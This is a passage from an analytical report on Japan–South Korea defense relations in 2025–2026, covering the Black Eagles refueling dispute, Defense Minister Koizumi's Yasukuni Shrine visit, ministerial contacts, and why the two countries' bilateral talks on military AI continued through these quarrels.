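In November 2025 South Korea asked Japan to refuel the Black Eagles on their way to an air show in Dubai. Japan refused because one of the team's aircraft had flown a routine drill over the disputed islets. According to press reports at the time, South Korea responded by not sending a military band to a Self-Defense Forces music festival in Tokyo and by postponing a naval rescue exercise planned for that month.

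According to The Korea Times, Ahn and Koizumi agreed by phone in December to settle the matter. The team refueled at Naha on January 28, and neither government had to change its position on the islets. The rescue exercise took longer to arrange, and the navies held it in June.

### Koizumi's visit to the Yasukuni Shrine

Koizumi went to Yasukuni Shrine on August 15, 2026, seven weeks after his trip to Seoul. On that date, Japan marks its 1945 surrender and South Korea celebrates its liberation from Japanese rule. Koizumi had also gone on August 15, 2025, as agriculture minister, so the South Korean government had reason to expect the visit.

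His new post as defense minister made the visit to Yasukuni Shrine more serious. The South Korean government objects more strongly when the visitor holds that post, Herald Business reported. No serving defense minister had gone for two years, according to the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. Prime Minister Takaichi stayed away, apparently to protect diplomatic relations, The Korea Times' *Japan's Takaichi skips controversial Yasukuni Shrine visit* (2026) reported.

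Seoul protested the same day. Its foreign ministry deplored the "anachronistic and historically oblivious acts" of Japanese leaders and summoned a senior diplomat from the Japanese embassy. Kim Hak-jo, the defense ministry's director general for international policy, summoned Japan's defense attaché, Takeshi Nagayoshi, according to The Korea Times' *Korea denounces Japanese officials' visits to Yasukuni Shrine* (2026). The ministry said the visit ran directly against both countries' efforts to build a future-oriented relationship, Herald Business reported.

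South Korea's ruling party and main opposition party both condemned the visit, so President Lee could not easily have ignored it. A spokesperson for Lee's party called it an anachronistic provocation, according to Segye Ilbo.

On August 18, despite the dispute with Seoul, Koizumi called cooperation with the United States and South Korea "critical" for security, as CNA's *Japan defence minister says US, South Korea cooperation 'critical' for security* (2026) reported. US President Donald Trump had just scaled back military drills with South Korea and criticized Seoul for not helping Washington fight Iran. This gave Tokyo a new reason to worry about the United States as a partner during its dispute with South Korea.

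#### The September forum

The ministers could next have met at the Seoul Defense Dialogue, from September 7 to 9. South Korea's defense ministry had invited Japan, and both governments had considered whether Koizumi should attend, according to Herald Business. Many people had expected him to come because senior defense officials from the two countries had been meeting often and relations were warming, as The Korea Herald's *Japan's defense minister to skip annual security dialogue in Seoul* (2026) noted. On September 4, South Korean media reported that he would not attend.

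Neither government gave a reason, but The Korea Herald suggested that the shrine visit might have affected the decision. It is unclear who wanted Koizumi to stay away. Seoul may have found it awkward to welcome him three weeks after its protest, or he may have preferred to avoid questions about the shrine.

Japan sent Vice Minister Atsushi Ando instead. Tokyo had often sent an official of that rank before Nakatani attended in 2025, so this was a return to normal practice and much milder than a boycott.

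Ando met South Korea's vice defense minister, Lee Doo-hee, at the forum on September 8. The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026) quotes a release in which Seoul's defense ministry said the two agreed to stay in touch and keep working on defense exchanges "based on mutual understanding and trust". The phrase is standard in such releases, but after the shrine visit it could also be a polite complaint.

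On September 15, Ahn and Koizumi spoke by video. Ahn offered condolences for a late-July earthquake in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. He reaffirmed the trust that the two countries had built during his tenure, according to The Korea Herald. Ahn left office a week later, so the call was partly a farewell. It restored contact between the ministers one month after the shrine visit, although nothing suggests that Koizumi apologized or promised not to go again.

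In October, less than two months after Seoul's protest against Koizumi, South Korea's second most senior defense official, Lee Doo-hee, visited Tokyo. He paid a courtesy call on Koizumi and discussed AI, among other subjects, with Ando.

### A new minister in Seoul

Kang Shin-chul succeeded Ahn on September 22. Kang and Koizumi held their first talks on October 28 in the Philippines, during a meeting of Southeast Asian defense ministers and their partners, according to 오 (2026), in *강신철 국방장관, 고이즈미 방위상에 'DMZ 北지뢰' 꺼냈다* ("Defense Minister Kang Shin-chul brings up North Korean mines in the Demilitarized Zone with Koizumi"). The two do not appear to have met again by early December.

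The meeting shows little more than that the new minister was willing to talk to Koizumi. Both would have gone to the Philippines anyway, and ministers hold many short meetings at such gatherings. A trip to Japan would be stronger evidence. Under the January agreement to take turns visiting, it is Kang's turn to travel next.

Ahn and Koizumi's friendship made some things easier. Koizumi's predecessor, Nakatani, had argued in September 2025 that "persistently fostering rapport" was essential to lasting cooperation, according to The Nation, and Koizumi took this advice further than most ministers would. During the June trip he posted photographs from Ahn's helicopter on social media and publicly thanked Ahn for the ride, Segye Ilbo reported. Such publicity made it harder for either ministry to treat the other as an opponent.

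The December phone call is the best evidence that the ministers' relationship solved a problem. But Ahn and Koizumi had met in person only once by then, so the call shows the value of direct contact more than that of friendship. By August they knew each other well, but Koizumi still visited the shrine. The vice ministers then met before the ministers spoke again.

Ahn's record also suggests that friendship was not the main cause. As an opposition lawmaker, he had attacked an earlier arrangement for sharing intelligence with Japan and the United States, saying it was "against all reason" to give Japan advanced information. He began cooperating with Japan as a minister in a government that wanted closer ties, and Kang serves the same president.

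Lee and Takaichi have kept up their own contacts. They met in Manila on November 17 and agreed that communication between their countries was more important than ever, and Lee accepted an invitation to visit Japan in January 2027, according to Yi (2026), in *Lee, Takaichi address upcoming US-China-Russia talks*. Their support probably matters more to the AI talks than Kang's personal rapport with Japan's defense minister.

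### Why the AI talks continued

One explanation is that officials in the two countries now keep working together during political disputes. The vice ministers met 24 days after the shrine visit and again a month later. In August 2024, Japan's then defense minister, Minoru Kihara, also visited the shrine, and the two governments still held their security policy talks in Tokyo that November. At the next round, in May 2026, they agreed to continue regular exchanges, according to The Nation's *Japan and South Korea deepen security coordination in Seoul* (2026). That round was held at a higher level, which also gave more senior officials a reason to keep the meetings on schedule.

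But the shrine visit was an easy test of the cooperation, because the navies had already held their rescue exercise and Koizumi had already visited Seoul. The one prominent event in the following weeks was the September forum, which Koizumi missed. If officials postponed a session on AI in August, nobody outside the two governments would know.

The AI talks may have continued because they were too minor to be worth stopping. They were an exchange of views, and neither country had money, equipment or troops at stake in them. Canceling them would have done Japan almost no harm, so it would have been a weak way for Seoul to show its anger.

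The refueling dispute complicates this explanation because Seoul reportedly stopped a band's trip and a rescue exercise over it. Governments cancel small events because doing so shows displeasure without giving up anything important. The AI talks are about as easy to give up as a concert, but they are private, so canceling them would send no public message. Their privacy probably protects them more than their small size does.

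That protection would weaken if the talks produced something visible. If the two navies planned to test a shared rescue model at their next exercise, and a quarrel led Seoul to postpone the exercise, the test would be delayed too. Once both navies relied on the model, each would have a reason to protect it, as both governments have with shared missile warnings. A project would be most vulnerable after the public learned of it but before either military needed it.

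Engineers could resume work with little loss after an interruption of one to three months. After five years, as in the radar dispute, much of their software would be obsolete and many of the people who built it would have moved to other jobs.

The disputes in the table had different causes, so the table does not necessarily show a steady improvement. The longest began with a dangerous encounter between two military crews, and it overlapped with the quarrel over forced labor. The two recent disputes were about a display team's flight and a minister's visit to a shrine, and they arose between governments that wanted to get along. They may therefore have been short because of Lee's and Takaichi's policies more than any lasting change in how the ministries work. Lee's term runs until 2030, but a Japanese prime minister can lose office at any time.

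The United States is now less certain to help settle disputes between Japan and South Korea. In 2019 Washington pressed Seoul to keep GSOMIA, its intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, but in August 2026 Trump was criticizing Seoul. If the United States is unreliable, the two countries have more reason to cooperate, but they also have no mediator when they quarrel.

Some disputes are predictable. A Japanese prefecture holds an event every February 22 to assert Japan's claim to the islets, Japan's annual defense white paper repeats the claim, and politicians visit the shrine every August. Officials can avoid scheduling a signing or a joint test close to those dates. Another incident at sea would be harder to manage because officials could not plan around it and it would involve the same navies that are now training together. It would also be the hardest test of the 2024 settlement.
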